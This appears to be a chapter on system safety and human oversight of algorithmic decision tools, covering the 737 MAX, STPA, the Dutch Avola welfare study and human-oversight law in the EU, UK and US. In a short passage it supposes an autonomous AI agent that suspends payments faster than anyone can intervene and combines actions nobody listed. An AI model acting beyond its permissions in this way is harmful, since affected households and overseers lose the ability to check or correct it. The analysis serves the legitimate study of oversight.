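Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on its tail. Boeing had already used MCAS on a military refuelling tanker, the KC-46. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that the software's success on the tanker was sufficient evidence of safety.

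But the two versions differed in important ways, as the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors measuring the angle of the nose to the airflow | At least two | One |
| Movements of the stabiliser | Once per activation | Repeated |
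| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the stick | Carry out a separate emergency procedure |

MCAS on the 737 MAX also changed during development. Boeing first designed it to activate only at high speeds, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, but in March 2016 approved a redesign that let it activate at lower speeds. According to Bellamy (2019), an international review found that the high-speed values came from the tanker and that Boeing added the low-speed values during flight testing. The review concluded that worst-case scenarios had not been adequately evaluated.

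On the Lion Air flight that crashed in 2018, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS activate more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not report this to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. It also got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because emphasising that it was new might have a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing says that it did not hide MCAS, and that its staff repeatedly named it to regulators and called it new.

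The crashes are an imperfect example of harm without component failure, because a sensor gave false readings and the House Committee found that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements. They better illustrate the portability trap described earlier, since a component's good record in one system didn't show that it was safe in another. The committee made a similar point about regulation. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the certification complied with the rules, and the committee took two crashes of a "compliant airplane" as evidence that the rules were flawed.

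A city that buys a benefits tool because it worked well elsewhere may be relying on the same kind of evidence. Staff in the first city may have called every claimant before suspending benefits, a safeguard like the tanker's second sensor.

### Losses, hazards and control loops

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, treats an accident as a failure of control rather than as a chain of broken parts. A *controller*, which can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, acts on a process and receives *feedback* about it. The controller also has a *process model*, its picture of the process's current state. When that picture is wrong, the controller can cause harm even when it acts as intended. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the MCAS flight-control software pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high.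 The pilots in the first crash also had an incomplete process model, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for finding such problems before an accident. The analyst:

1. defines the *losses*, the outcomes that the people concerned want to prevent;
2. lists the *hazards*, the states of the system that would lead to a loss in bad enough conditions;
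3. draws the *control structure*, showing who controls what and what feedback they get;
4. looks for *unsafe control actions*, the actions or omissions that would bring about a hazard;
5. builds *loss scenarios*, which explain why somebody would act that way and how the loss would follow.

In the fourth step, the analyst uses Leveson's standard list to check whether each action in the control structure could lead to harm if the controller doesn't take it, takes it, takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The analyst often has to correct the drawing of the control structure as a result.

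### The Avola study

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA to Avola, a tool that caseworkers in a Dutch municipality use when deciding whether someone is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola is a *business rule engine*, software that applies written rules, and it contains no machine learning. Its rules are based on the law on eligibility, and legal experts check that they match it. The caseworker makes the final decision.

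The researchers started with the municipality's algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms it uses. They drew a preliminary map of Avola and its surroundings. Six people then corrected and extended it: two municipal staff, two from municipal ombudsmen's offices and two from civil society organisations. The researchers combined the six maps and did the rest of the analysis themselves.

They identified three losses: an eligible person is refused benefits, the system's performance deteriorates, and a person can't contest a decision. (The deterioration is arguably a hazard, because it harms nobody until it leads to a wrong decision.) One hazard behind the wrongful refusal was that people can't see how Avola reaches its results. A more specific version was that caseworkers rely on Avola too much.

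The control structure extends from the caseworker to the Dutch Senate. This table shows part of it.

| Controller | What it controls | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | The decision on an application | Avola's recommendation, the applicant's data, complaints |
| Developer | The rules in Avola | Incident reports, requests for changes |
| Aldermen (senior city politicians) | Whether the municipality uses Avola | Results of risk assessments |
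| Ombudsman | Investigations of complaints | Citizens' accounts, municipal documents |

In the study's first scenario, which is hypothetical, the unsafe control action is the caseworker approving a wrong recommendation from Avola. Avola checks an applicant's details against the national population register and Suwinet, a network through which Dutch public bodies share data on work and income. The check fails because the details are out of date, perhaps because the applicant didn't report a change or a database had a fault, and Avola recommends a refusal. The caseworker thinks of Avola as software that simply implements the law, so they don't suspect an error and refuse the application, leaving an eligible person without benefits.

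Even if the rules in Avola translate the law perfectly, the caseworker's process model is wrong, because correct rules can still produce a wrong answer from wrong data. A participant from a civil society organisation also pointed out that the register stresses the caseworker's final say but can't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, for instance, or have to justify each disagreement with Avola to quality assurance staff.

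The later scenarios concern the refused applicant. A complaint goes back to the caseworker who handled the case. The municipality doesn't track error rates, so it may treat each complaint as a separate matter and never ask the developer for a correction. Its fundamental rights assessment describes errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The assessment also mentions legal tests of the rules without describing them, which leaves the ombudsman with little to examine. An organisation that wanted to sue would struggle to find evidence. The researchers found no evidence in the assessment that Avola had violated anybody's rights, but the assessment had too little detail to rule this out.

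### Turning the failed check into requirements

De Troya and colleagues present the scenarios without listing fixes. A municipality could derive requirements from the first scenario by asking, at each point, what would have prevented the refusal.

| Part of the system | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | When a data check fails, Avola must return "cannot determine" and name the missing fact. It must never recommend refusal because of a failed check. | Run applications with deliberately failed checks before each release |
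| Interface | Every recommendation to refuse must show the facts it depends on, where each came from and when somebody last confirmed it. | Plant outdated facts in test files and count how many caseworkers notice |
| Staffing | Before refusing, the caseworker must confirm those facts with the applicant. The workload must allow time for this, and disagreeing with Avola must not take more paperwork than agreeing. | Compare the number of refusals with the number of recorded conversations |
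| Appeal | The refusal letter must list the facts used. A different caseworker must handle the complaint, and the municipality must record the cause of each error and report repeated ones to the developer. | Recheck a random sample of refusals that nobody contested |

The requirement for the tool takes the least work to meet and would prevent this scenario by itself. It wouldn't help if the check succeeded but returned an old address, because Avola could not detect that the applicant had moved. The other requirements cover that case but take more staff time. If the municipality refuses 60 applications a month and each conversation takes 20 minutes, caseworkers need another 20 hours a month.

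New requirements can also create new hazards. Once Avola can return "cannot determine", an application can sit in that state for weeks while the applicant has no money. In STPA's terms, the caseworker's decision comes too late. The municipality would need a deadline for resolving failed checks and perhaps an advance payment for people still waiting after the deadline. It would then have to analyse the advance payments for hazards in the same way.

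### Lessons from past disasters

Kroll and colleagues argue that the AI industry is repeating organisational failures that safety researchers have studied for decades. They draw six lessons.

| Lesson | Past case | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | The Challenger space shuttle | Developers treat benchmark results as safety |
| Incentives favour growth over safety | The 737 MAX | Safety reviewers can't veto a release |
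| Permanent rushing uses up safety margins | The submarine USS Scorpion, lost after the US Navy cut back its overhaul | Companies release test versions that others come to depend on |
| Organisations suppress bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Companies sideline research on harms |
| Safe components don't make a safe system | Chernobyl | Developers leave safety to filters and certified models |
| Organisations push responsibility onto operators | The 2018 Uber crash | A human in the loop takes the blame |

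An internal stress test showed that the bank's bond holdings were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, and the bank responded by changing a core assumption in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, it had to sell bonds at a loss, and the run that followed destroyed it. A benefits agency could make the same mistake if it responded to a bad audit by redefining "error".

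These cases are useful for deciding what to look for, but they can't show how much each condition raises the risk. Kroll and colleagues chose organisations that had suffered disasters, and many others rush their staff and dislike bad news without suffering a disaster. To estimate the added risk, researchers would have to compare organisations that had disasters with those that didn't.

Kroll and colleagues also argue that most current work on AI safety tests or improves components. Their examples are benchmark scores for bias or accuracy, *alignment training* (which aims to make a model behave as its developers want), deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, filters on a model's outputs, and audits that examine only the model. They consider these component-level properties necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. This limited claim is sound. If a language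 model replaced Avola and answered every question in a benefits-law exam correctly, its score would not show whether the municipality had the applicant's current address.

The same standard applies to organisational remedies, and Kroll and colleagues mostly accept this. They cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had limited effects, partly because co-workers recognised it as a formality. They also note that little research has examined whether documenting datasets and models makes systems safer.

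Teams that keep large websites running use a more promising remedy. They agree in advance on an "error budget", such as a maximum amount of downtime, and delay new features when a service exceeds it. Managers can usually overrule them, but doing so has drawbacks. The benefits agency could similarly agree to switch off its tool if more than half of a month's suspensions turned out to be groundless. In the example above, the figure would be 46%. Amsterdam did something similar when it decided what to measure before its welfare pilot, and then stopped the pilot.

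### The case for work on components

The 737 MAX case also supports the argument for working on components. The first three safety issues listed in FAA (2022), the regulator's summary of its review of the aircraft, are the use of a single sensor, the repeated MCAS commands and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. All three are features of one subsystem. Boeing might have corrected them sooner under better management, but the aircraft became safer only when engineers changed the design. However, engineers had to consider the whole aircraft, including its pilots, to see that these features were dangerous.

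Component quality matters most when a tool acts with little human involvement. With the reviewer from the earlier worked example, halving the tool's error rate from 5% to 2.5% cuts the final error rate by roughly a quarter, from 5.85% to about 4.4%. With no reviewer, the final error rate also halves. An AI agent that could open an investigation, suspend the payment and write to the claimant within a minute would leave nobody time to intervene, so the household would depend mainly on the model's behaviour and the limits on what the agent could do.

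Kroll and colleagues reject questions that treat risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, because they think such questions distract from how risks arise in real systems. That rejection doesn't follow from system safety. In STAMP's terms, a model that acts by itself is a controller, so an analyst should ask how it could act unsafely even when the organisation around it works well. Alignment training is one way to limit those unsafe actions.

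Autonomy also makes STPA harder to apply. The method starts from a list of the actions each controller can take. A caseworker's list is short (grant, refuse, ask for more information), while a general-purpose agent with access to email and a payment system can combine its actions in ways nobody has listed. Kroll and colleagues also ask whether the method needs to change for systems that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following a written procedure. An organisation can make the analysis manageable through a technical measure, restricting the agent's permissions, for example by letting it recommend suspensions but not carry them out. An analysis of the whole system can show which permissions to remove.

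### Working backwards from the harm

*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, applies similar reasoning to policy. It favours measures that prevent harms over those that reduce the hazards of particular components. Its terms differ slightly from Leveson's. A *harm* is a negative effect that has happened, and a *hazard* is the probability of a future harm. The essay criticises regulators and companies for starting with something a model can do and then working out how it might hurt people. It proposes starting with the harm, mapping everything that contributes to it and choosing the best places to intervene.

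The essay's example is Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. Much of the attention went to the broken levees, and a new flood control system cost $14.5 billion. The essay argues that weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure also contributed to the deaths, so stronger levees fixed only part of the problem.

In the benefits agency, the harm is that 120 households a month with correct claims lose their income during an investigation. An engineer might halve the tool's wrong flags, which would spare about 60 households if the caseworker referred the same share of them as before. The agency could spare all 120 by continuing to pay during investigations, but it would also keep paying the 140 wrong claims for some weeks and might not recover the money. Neither option is obviously right, but an agency that considered only improving the tool would never compare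 them.

The essay also recommends that outsiders help assess risks, because the companies that build and use AI lack independence and some of the relevant expertise. It proposes that deployers assess the risks of their own use of a tool rather than every risk the tool might pose. The agency would then consult debt advisers or claimants' organisations about suspended payments, since they know what happens to a household in its third week without money.

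Preventing harm is a better goal than reducing a hazard when the harm is frequent enough to observe, as with the suspended households the agency can count every month. The goal is less helpful when the harm is rare or hasn't happened yet, because nobody can measure the result directly and the probability of a component failing may be the best available evidence. An airline, for example, can't wait for crashes to find out whether a second sensor helps. The essay accepts that model evaluations are necessary, so the disagreement is about how much of the money and attention they should get.

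### Does STPA find more?

Some comparisons favour STPA. In 2014 Takuto Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues published an analysis of a Japanese cargo spacecraft whose designers had used *fault tree analysis*, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Using STPA, the team found every hazardous scenario in the fault tree, along with additional causes. But Leveson invented STPA, and the team was analysing a design that others had already studied.

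Sardar Sulaman and colleagues later compared STPA with *failure mode and effects analysis*, which lists the ways each component could fail. They applied both methods to a system that helps cars avoid collisions. Both found nearly all the same types of hazard, but STPA found more software errors and slightly more problems with interactions, while the other method found more component failures. This suggests that the methods complement each other and that an organisation using only STPA could miss some component failures.

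These studies count the hazards and causes that analysts identified, not the accidents prevented, and a longer list may contain many trivial items. Both also concerned machines with fairly well-defined commands. Kroll and colleagues consider it an open question whether STAMP is also useful for AI systems. De Troya and colleagues report finding hazards that nobody could have identified from the algorithm register alone, but the register is a short public description, not a method for finding hazards. In a stronger test, a second team would analyse Avola using a conventional risk assessment, with the same access to staff and documents.

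STPA also doesn't indicate how often a scenario will occur. This is deliberate, since Leveson thinks analysts can't know the probabilities in complex systems. An agency with a limited budget still has to decide which of 50 scenarios to deal with first. For the failed data check, it could start by counting how many checks fail each month and how many of those end in a refusal.

The amount of work depends on the size of the control structure. Applying Leveson's four questions to 20 control actions gives 80 combinations to examine, and each unsafe one can have several scenarios. In the Avola study, the mapping workshops took three hours, or 18 hours of participants' time, on top of the interviews, an earlier workshop and the researchers' own analysis. The researchers asked participants only to map the system because the full method was so complex. Municipal staff had already lacked the expertise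 or resources to complete parts of the rights assessment, so a small municipality would probably need outside help with STPA.

The results also depend on who takes part. The civil society participants added complaint channels and asked about the technology and the risk assessments. Municipal staff added the political bodies that oversee Avola. The ombudsmen's staff added the least, mainly organisations that support citizens, and one of them described the contact between citizen and caseworker as "the only human connection" on the map. These differences are a reason to involve several groups, but they also mean an analysis by municipal staff alone would have looked quite different. All six participants started from the same preliminary map, which probably made their versions more alike. The study doesn't show whether trained analysts would agree with one another. To test that, researchers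 could give several teams the same documents and compare the unsafe control actions they list.

### Where the system ends

The Avola map includes the Dutch Senate, and someone could extend it to the housing market, the tax system or the schools that teach people to fill in forms. Critics can reasonably object that an approach that treats everything as part of the system gives a regulator nothing definite to require. Kroll and colleagues concede that it is often hard to say exactly where a system ends.

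In STPA, analysts put inside the boundary whatever the people responsible for the analysis can change, and treat the rest as conditions the system has to withstand. The benefits agency can't change when rent is due, so it should assume that a suspended household will owe rent within a month. It can change its rule on suspensions, so that rule belongs inside. Each organisation can draw a clear boundary this way, although the boundaries may differ. Benefit law, for example, is outside the agency's boundary but inside the ministry's.

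This answer makes it easy for the organisation to protect itself. Managers who would rather not discuss the investigators' budget can declare it fixed and look for hazards only in the caseworker's behaviour. A detailed analysis limited in this way could be worse than a vague one because, as Kroll and colleagues warn, people may assume that a system that passes is safe. If the agency published its list of what it treated as fixed, claimants, auditors or the city council could challenge it.

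The agency can also use later incidents to test the boundary. Whenever it wrongly suspends a payment, it could check whether the cause appears in its analysis. If most causes do, the boundary was probably wide enough, and the agency should ask why its safeguards failed. If many causes came from outside the boundary, such as a change in how employers report wages, the agency should widen it.

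## What current law asks of human oversight

A benefits agency can't change the law on automated decisions, so it would treat the law as a fixed condition in a hazard analysis. Much of the law assumes that a person who checks a tool's output will correct its mistakes. Green compared this assumption in 41 policies with research on how people use algorithms.

### Three kinds of rule

Green found the documents by searching for recent laws and proposals and by reading academic and press coverage. Green also collected manuals, policies and court cases about two controversial US tools, criminal justice risk assessments and Allegheny County's child-welfare score. Of the 41 documents, 23 are laws or bills, eight are policy guidance and ten concern those tools. The counts show what prominent policies have in common rather than what is typical worldwide, because the sample isn't random.

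| Central idea | Documents | Typical rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A machine may not decide alone, or the person affected gets extra rights if it does | Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law |
| Human discretion | 14 | A person must be free to depart from the tool | Canada's rule that a human makes the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
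| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | The person's involvement must be more than a formality | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

Twelve of the laws on solely automated decisions let the person affected ask for human review afterwards. All ten documents about the US tools emphasise discretion. Allegheny County, for example, expected "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" from its score because its staff were willing to use their own judgement.

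The requirement for "meaningful" input is meant to stop organisations from satisfying the law by having someone approve a tool's output without scrutiny. Green found no precise definition of "meaningful" in these documents, but three elements recur. The reviewer must be able to disagree with the tool, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the tool's output.

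### Green's two objections

Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies require of them. Limits on "solely" automated decisions don't cover most of the controversial tools, because in criminal justice and child welfare a person usually makes the final decision. An organisation that the limits cover can avoid them by adding someone who approves every decision. A right to human review after a decision helps only people who know about it and can pursue it, and the harm may already have happened by then.

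Discretion rules put a person in charge, but Green cites evidence that people often use their discretion badly. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Judges have often erred in the other direction by overriding recommendations to release defendants. Green argues that requiring "meaningful" input adds little, because most reviewers in high-stakes settings already have permission to disagree, explanations can make people trust wrong outputs, and automation bias persists even after people are trained.

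The other objection is that human oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult the COMPAS risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular. The score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, but if it does change sentences, it raises the due process concern that led the court to insist on discretion.

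Officials and vendors can then blame the reviewer. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Green doesn't excuse the officers' work, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they had decided to use such a system.

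### How well the objections have held up

Later evidence supports a weaker claim than "people can't oversee algorithms." Reviewers catch some errors, although in the meta-analyses described earlier, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The evidence gives good support to the advice that nobody should rely on a reviewer whose performance they haven't measured.

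Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy. They observe that companies and policymakers tell users to "double-check" an agent's work, but that current products give users almost no means of doing so well. They also argue that long use of automation weakens the critical skills that checking requires. Their position paper draws on earlier research and offers no new measurements of how many of an agent's errors people miss. Their conclusion is more hopeful than Green's, since they want developers and deployers to design for the overseer's needs.

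There is less evidence that oversight rules legitimise bad tools. Establishing this would require knowing what officials would have done without the rule. Most of Green's examples show officials using human review to defend a tool, but not that they would otherwise have rejected it. *Loomis* is the strongest example, because the court made judicial discretion a condition of its approval. Amsterdam is some evidence against this claim, because the city had built human review into Smart Check and still withdrew the tool when the pilot went badly.

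Green also criticises guidance that treats a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the tool too often. This criticism seems right, since the earlier calculation showed that a reviewer of an accurate tool may do best by overriding only about 1% of outputs. A regulator who counted overrides would wrongly conclude that this reviewer was approving outputs without checking them, and could raise the error rate by demanding more overrides.

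### "Solely automated" decisions in European courts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

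Read literally, this wording leaves the loophole Green describes, because an agency could avoid the article by having a caseworker click "approve". Two sets of rulings have narrowed the loophole.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that somebody will repay a loan. After a bank refused a loan to a woman with a poor score, SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise the agency would owe people no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

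Under the ruling, a score can fall under Article 22 even if a human makes the final decision. The ruling would probably cover a benefits tool whose flags nearly always led to a suspension. It is less clear that it covers the agency in the running example, where the caseworker clears 240 of the 500 flagged claims. The court set no percentage at which reliance on a score counts as strong.

The Uber cases concerned the quality of human involvement. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and said that employees had reviewed the cases. In 2021 a Dutch district court accepted that the decisions were therefore not solely automated. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, because Uber hadn't shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. For instance, Uber had not adequately explained the employees' qualifications,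 and nobody had spoken to the drivers. In a related case, the court also ordered Uber to explain how its software allocated rides and set fares.

The court in the Uber ruling usefully required the company to produce evidence that a person took part, rather than simply assert it. But the court was deciding whether Article 22 applied, so it did not have to consider whether Uber's employees caught errors. A well-qualified employee who phones every driver could satisfy such a court and still be wrong about who committed fraud. *Better together* notes that the Court of Justice has also linked meaningful human intervention to fairness in earlier cases, but that link is legal reasoning rather than a finding about accuracy.

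### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, instead sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system that profiles people for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III is high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. Those purposes include hiring, credit scoring, policing and deciding who gets public benefits. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also qualify, under Annex I. The Act isn't meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people, so it may not apply to Avola, the Dutch rule engine described earlier.

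The table follows the official text as it appears in the European Commission's *Article 14* and *Article 26*.

| Clause | Who must act | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use |
| 14(2) | Provider | Aim oversight at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse |
| 14(3) | Provider, deployer | Match oversight to the risk, autonomy and context. The provider builds measures in, specifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both |
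| 14(4) | Provider | Enable the reviewer to (a) understand the system's limits and notice faults, (b) stay aware of automation bias, (c) interpret outputs correctly, (d) disregard or reverse them and (e) stop the system |
| 14(5) | Provider, deployer | For remote biometric identification, have two competent people separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. The law may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum |
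| 26(1) | Deployer | Use the system according to the provider's instructions |
| 26(2) | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| 26(3) | Deployer | Remains free to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures |
| 26(4) | Deployer | Ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
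| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system, suspend it and alert others if it presents a risk, and report serious incidents |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the system's logs for at least six months |
| 26(7) | Employers | Tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work |
| 26(8) | Public bodies | Register their use, and don't use a system that is missing from the EU database |
| 26(9) | Deployer | Use the provider's information in any data protection impact assessment |
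| 26(10) | Police | Obtain authorisation for a targeted biometric search of recorded material, usually beforehand or within 48 hours |
| 26(11) | Deployer | Tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists a decision about them |
| 26(12) | Deployer | Cooperate with the authorities |

The reviewer appears in the middle column only as one of the two people confirming a biometric match on the deployer's behalf. Article 14 lists what a reviewer must be *able* to do, and the provider must make that possible. The deployer must then choose a suitable person and support them. This division of work is sensible and makes it somewhat harder to treat the caseworker as the one who broke the law when a tool fails. However, the Act doesn't stop an agency from disciplining the caseworker under the agency's own rules.

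The two articles also differ in how much they cover beyond the overseer's interaction with the system. Banks criticises the Act for treating oversight mainly as a relationship between a system and its designated human. This criticism is fair to Article 14 but less fair to Article 26(2), which requires overseers to have the necessary authority. An aged-care assessor with no power to change a tool's result, as in Australia, would clearly lack it.

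Neither article mentions time, so it is harder to say how much of it the law requires. The caseworker with just under 17 minutes per file could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to telephone an employer. The agency could reply that Article 26(3) leaves staffing to the deployer. I think the caseworker has the better argument, because Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise resources "for the purpose of implementing" oversight, and an impossible workload would defeat that purpose. But a regulator or court will have to settle the question.

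Article 14(4)(b), on automation bias, is probably the weakest clause. It requires awareness of the bias, which is odd when the aim is for people to catch mistakes. A provider could try to satisfy it with an on-screen warning or a page in the manual. General training about the bias has a poor record, as described earlier.

Neither article requires anyone to measure how many wrong outputs reviewers correct, although Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the caseworker's screen has an override button, and an experiment with planted errors could show whether caseworkers press it at the right times. If regulators accept the checklist alone,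 Green's objection will apply to the AI Act much as it did to the older laws.

### The new dates and the missing standards

None of the requirements in the table is binding yet. Most would have applied from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Published accounts give different dates for its adoption because the process had several steps. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council approved the text on 29 June. Their presidents signed it on 8 July, which is the date in its official title. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

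| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as benefits, credit and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules are more lenient for tools already on the market. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system before December 2027 can keep using it without meeting the new requirements unless the design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling copies of the unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. If the benefits agency installed its tool in 2026, its claimants might therefore wait until 2030 for the protection of Article 26(2), although the GDPR protects them in the meantime.

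The postponement did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it softened a related duty. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to "support the development" of that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Once it applies, Article 26 will still require deployers to give overseers of high-risk systems the necessary competence and training.

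The main official reason for the delay was that the *harmonised standards*, technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, were late. Once the Official Journal has published a reference to a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. The Commission originally asked for the AI standards by April 2025, and the bodies have been drafting one that covers human oversight, logging and transparency. In July 2026 the European Union was still citing delays to the standards, alternative guidance and the appointment of national authorities. Until a standard on oversight exists, each provider has to work out for itself what "effectively" means.

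A standard could resolve some of the open questions, such as by requiring tests with representative users and planted errors. It could also reduce oversight to a list of documents. Because Article 14 is addressed to providers, even a good standard for it might give a benefits agency little guidance on caseloads. The July amendment helps slightly by requiring the Commission to also issue guidelines on the deployer's duties in Article 26.

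### The UK defines meaningful involvement

The UK kept Article 22 almost unchanged after it left the EU. *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's local councils, explains that human review had two roles under that law. It helped determine whether a decision was solely automated. For decisions that were, it was also one of the safeguards the organisation had to offer.

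The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the article with four new ones, which have applied since February 2026.

- *Article 22A* treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision.
- *Article 22B* restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.
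- *Article 22C* requires safeguards for significant decisions. The organisation must inform people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.
- *Article 22D* lets a minister make regulations about what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

The definition is stricter than a reference only to "solely" automated decisions, because a rubber stamp clearly doesn't meet it. But the new law also makes such decisions easier to take. Where no sensitive data are involved, an organisation no longer needs to fit within the old exceptions for contracts, legal authority or consent, as long as it has some lawful basis and provides the safeguards. People can still contest a decision, so Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, overstated the change when she told a parliamentary committee that the Act had helped to "decimate"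 people's protections, as Computer Weekly reported. Still, the law now relies more on people objecting after the event, the arrangement Green considered weakest.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September 2026, describes UK law on AI as "patchy and confused". Crick quotes its conclusion that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output.

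Given the evidence on anchoring, this kind of independence is difficult to achieve if the reviewer sees the output first. Crick proposes three tests of whether human involvement has substance: controllability, authority and contestability. He argues that an organisation that claims meaningful oversight should have evidence for it. The Uber judges applied much the same principle. A claimant would have to go to court to benefit from it, but a regulator could ask for the evidence before anyone was harmed.

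The committee also objects that large technology companies can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify risks. It calls for an AI Bill, a new regulator, and bans on the most dangerous uses. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for both developers and deployers. Such duties would help a council that can't inspect the model it has bought, but only the council can give its caseworkers more time.

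A committee's recommendations don't bind the government. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government made no commitments by the deadline for its response. For now, Articles 22A to 22D are the main UK rules on automated decisions, and a minister could use regulations to change what counts as "meaningful" human involvement.

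### Federal guidance and state law in the United States

The US has no general federal statute on human review of automated decisions. Federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such tools before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, provide suitable human oversight, and offer affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using any tool that doesn't meet the requirements, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements in writing.

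As written, the combination is fairly close to a sociotechnical approach, since it covers training and appeals as well as the model. But the memorandum lets each agency decide what counts as "suitable" oversight. It also binds only federal agencies, so it would not apply to a bank or a state welfare office.

State laws vary more. Washington's facial recognition law, one of the policies in Green's survey, defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone who has been trained and has the authority to alter the decision. This partly answers the complaint that nobody defines the term, but the definition includes nothing about results.

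California's privacy regulator has written a more demanding version for businesses, which must comply from January 2027. Its rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. A business escapes them only if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. If former employees described Cigna's reviews accurately, its doctors would have struggled to meet the second condition. (Whether the rules would cover an insurer's claims is a separate matter, because they exempt some health and insurance data.)

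California's rule still lets a business avoid duties by adding a reviewer, so the incentive that worries Green remains. The rule makes this harder because the reviewer has to do some real analysis, but a business could meet all three conditions with a reviewer who makes decisions worse.

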